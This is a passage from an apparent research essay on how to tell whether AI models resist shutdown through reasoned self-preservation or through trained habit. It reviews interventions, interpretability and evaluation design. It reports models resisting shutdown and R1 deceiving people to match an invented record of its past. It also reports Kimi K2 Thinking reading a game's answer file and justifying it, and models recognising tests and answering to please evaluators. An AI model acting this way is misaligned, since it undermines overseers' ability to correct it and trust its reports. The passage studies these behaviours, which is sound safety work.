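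They conclude that R1 had misunderstood what the developers wanted. That is plausible, but the changes may also have made the threat easier to overlook, or amounted to an instruction to disregard it. A cleaner test would keep the consequences clearly stated and add that the developers want the model's best score.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it can be hard to know what a change to the situation alters. They still found such changes far more useful for checking an explanation than anything else they tried, and they recommend combining several methods. In one case, Kimi K2.5 was improving a letter to investors when it discovered that the company's product helped a government track an ethnic minority. It disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical problem cut the rate to 35%, and removing several other possible reasons as well cut it to about 3%.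 Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after other reasons were gone, so testing one cause at a time would have missed its effect.

The researchers also found a motive that fits none of the columns in the table of predictions. In one test, R1 deceived people, apparently to stay consistent with a record of its past behavior that the researchers had invented. A model might likewise resist shutdown because its record shows that it resisted before.

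Looking inside the model can help choose between the remaining explanations. If researchers could find the computation that predicts "the bugs will stay unfixed" and disable it, resistance based on reasoning should fall, while resistance from a fixed habit should continue. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines the more modest question of whether changing a small model's internal activity can shift its choices from "keep" to "stop" without affecting unrelated tasks. Success would show that the activity influences the choice, but not that the model had a motive for choosing "keep".

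Even a computation that resembled fear of death would not show which explanation is correct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models trained to play human-like characters may develop internal mechanisms that imitate parts of human psychology, so imitation could go much deeper than a model's choice of words.

### Where the tests fail

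People and models can both give reasons that had nothing to do with their actions. *Why did my model do that?* describes a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking read the file containing the answer. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when asked about the same record as someone else's action. One reader doubted that the model was lying and thought it reasoned differently in the two contexts. Either way, its explanation is poor evidence of why it opened the file. An official's memo can mislead in the same way if she wrote it to justify a decision she had already made.

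Models may also recognize the test. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap, and sided with the user because they expected evaluators to reward that. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to make shutdown tests harder to recognize by inserting shutdown requests at different points in ordinary tasks, including software repairs. This also avoids relying on a fixed set of scenarios that might leak into training data. Varying the timing can also help show whether an agent resists because it cares about finishing, since such an agent should resist less when stopping would interfere little with its task. But these tests don't show whether a model would have acted earlier to prevent the request.

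That omission is common. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, discusses two studies of self-preservation and finds that neither looked at long-term prevention, gathering resources or hiding abilities. Both put models in dramatic situations that called for an immediate response. The review concludes that this evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. A ten-minute experiment would also miss slow strategies like that of Britain's Youth Justice Board, which spent years making allies.

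Researchers can check their tests on models whose history they know, such as the ones trained to argue for their survival in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Training examples that gave the model a personal stake in continuing had a stronger effect than those that mentioned only practical losses, such as unfinished work. If a test for reasoned self-preservation were positive for these models, researchers would have to find out whether the training had taught the models to reason about survival or whether the test was wrong.

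Both explanations could be right, because selection can produce a model that reasons about its survival. Researchers can test how the behavior works now by presenting the model with a better successor and a threat it has never met. If it stops resisting shutdown as soon as the successor is available, and invents a sensible defense against the new threat, it is very probably reasoning. To test where the behavior came from, they can train a second copy without interruptions that lower its reward. If that copy never resists, selection produced the reasoning in the first model.
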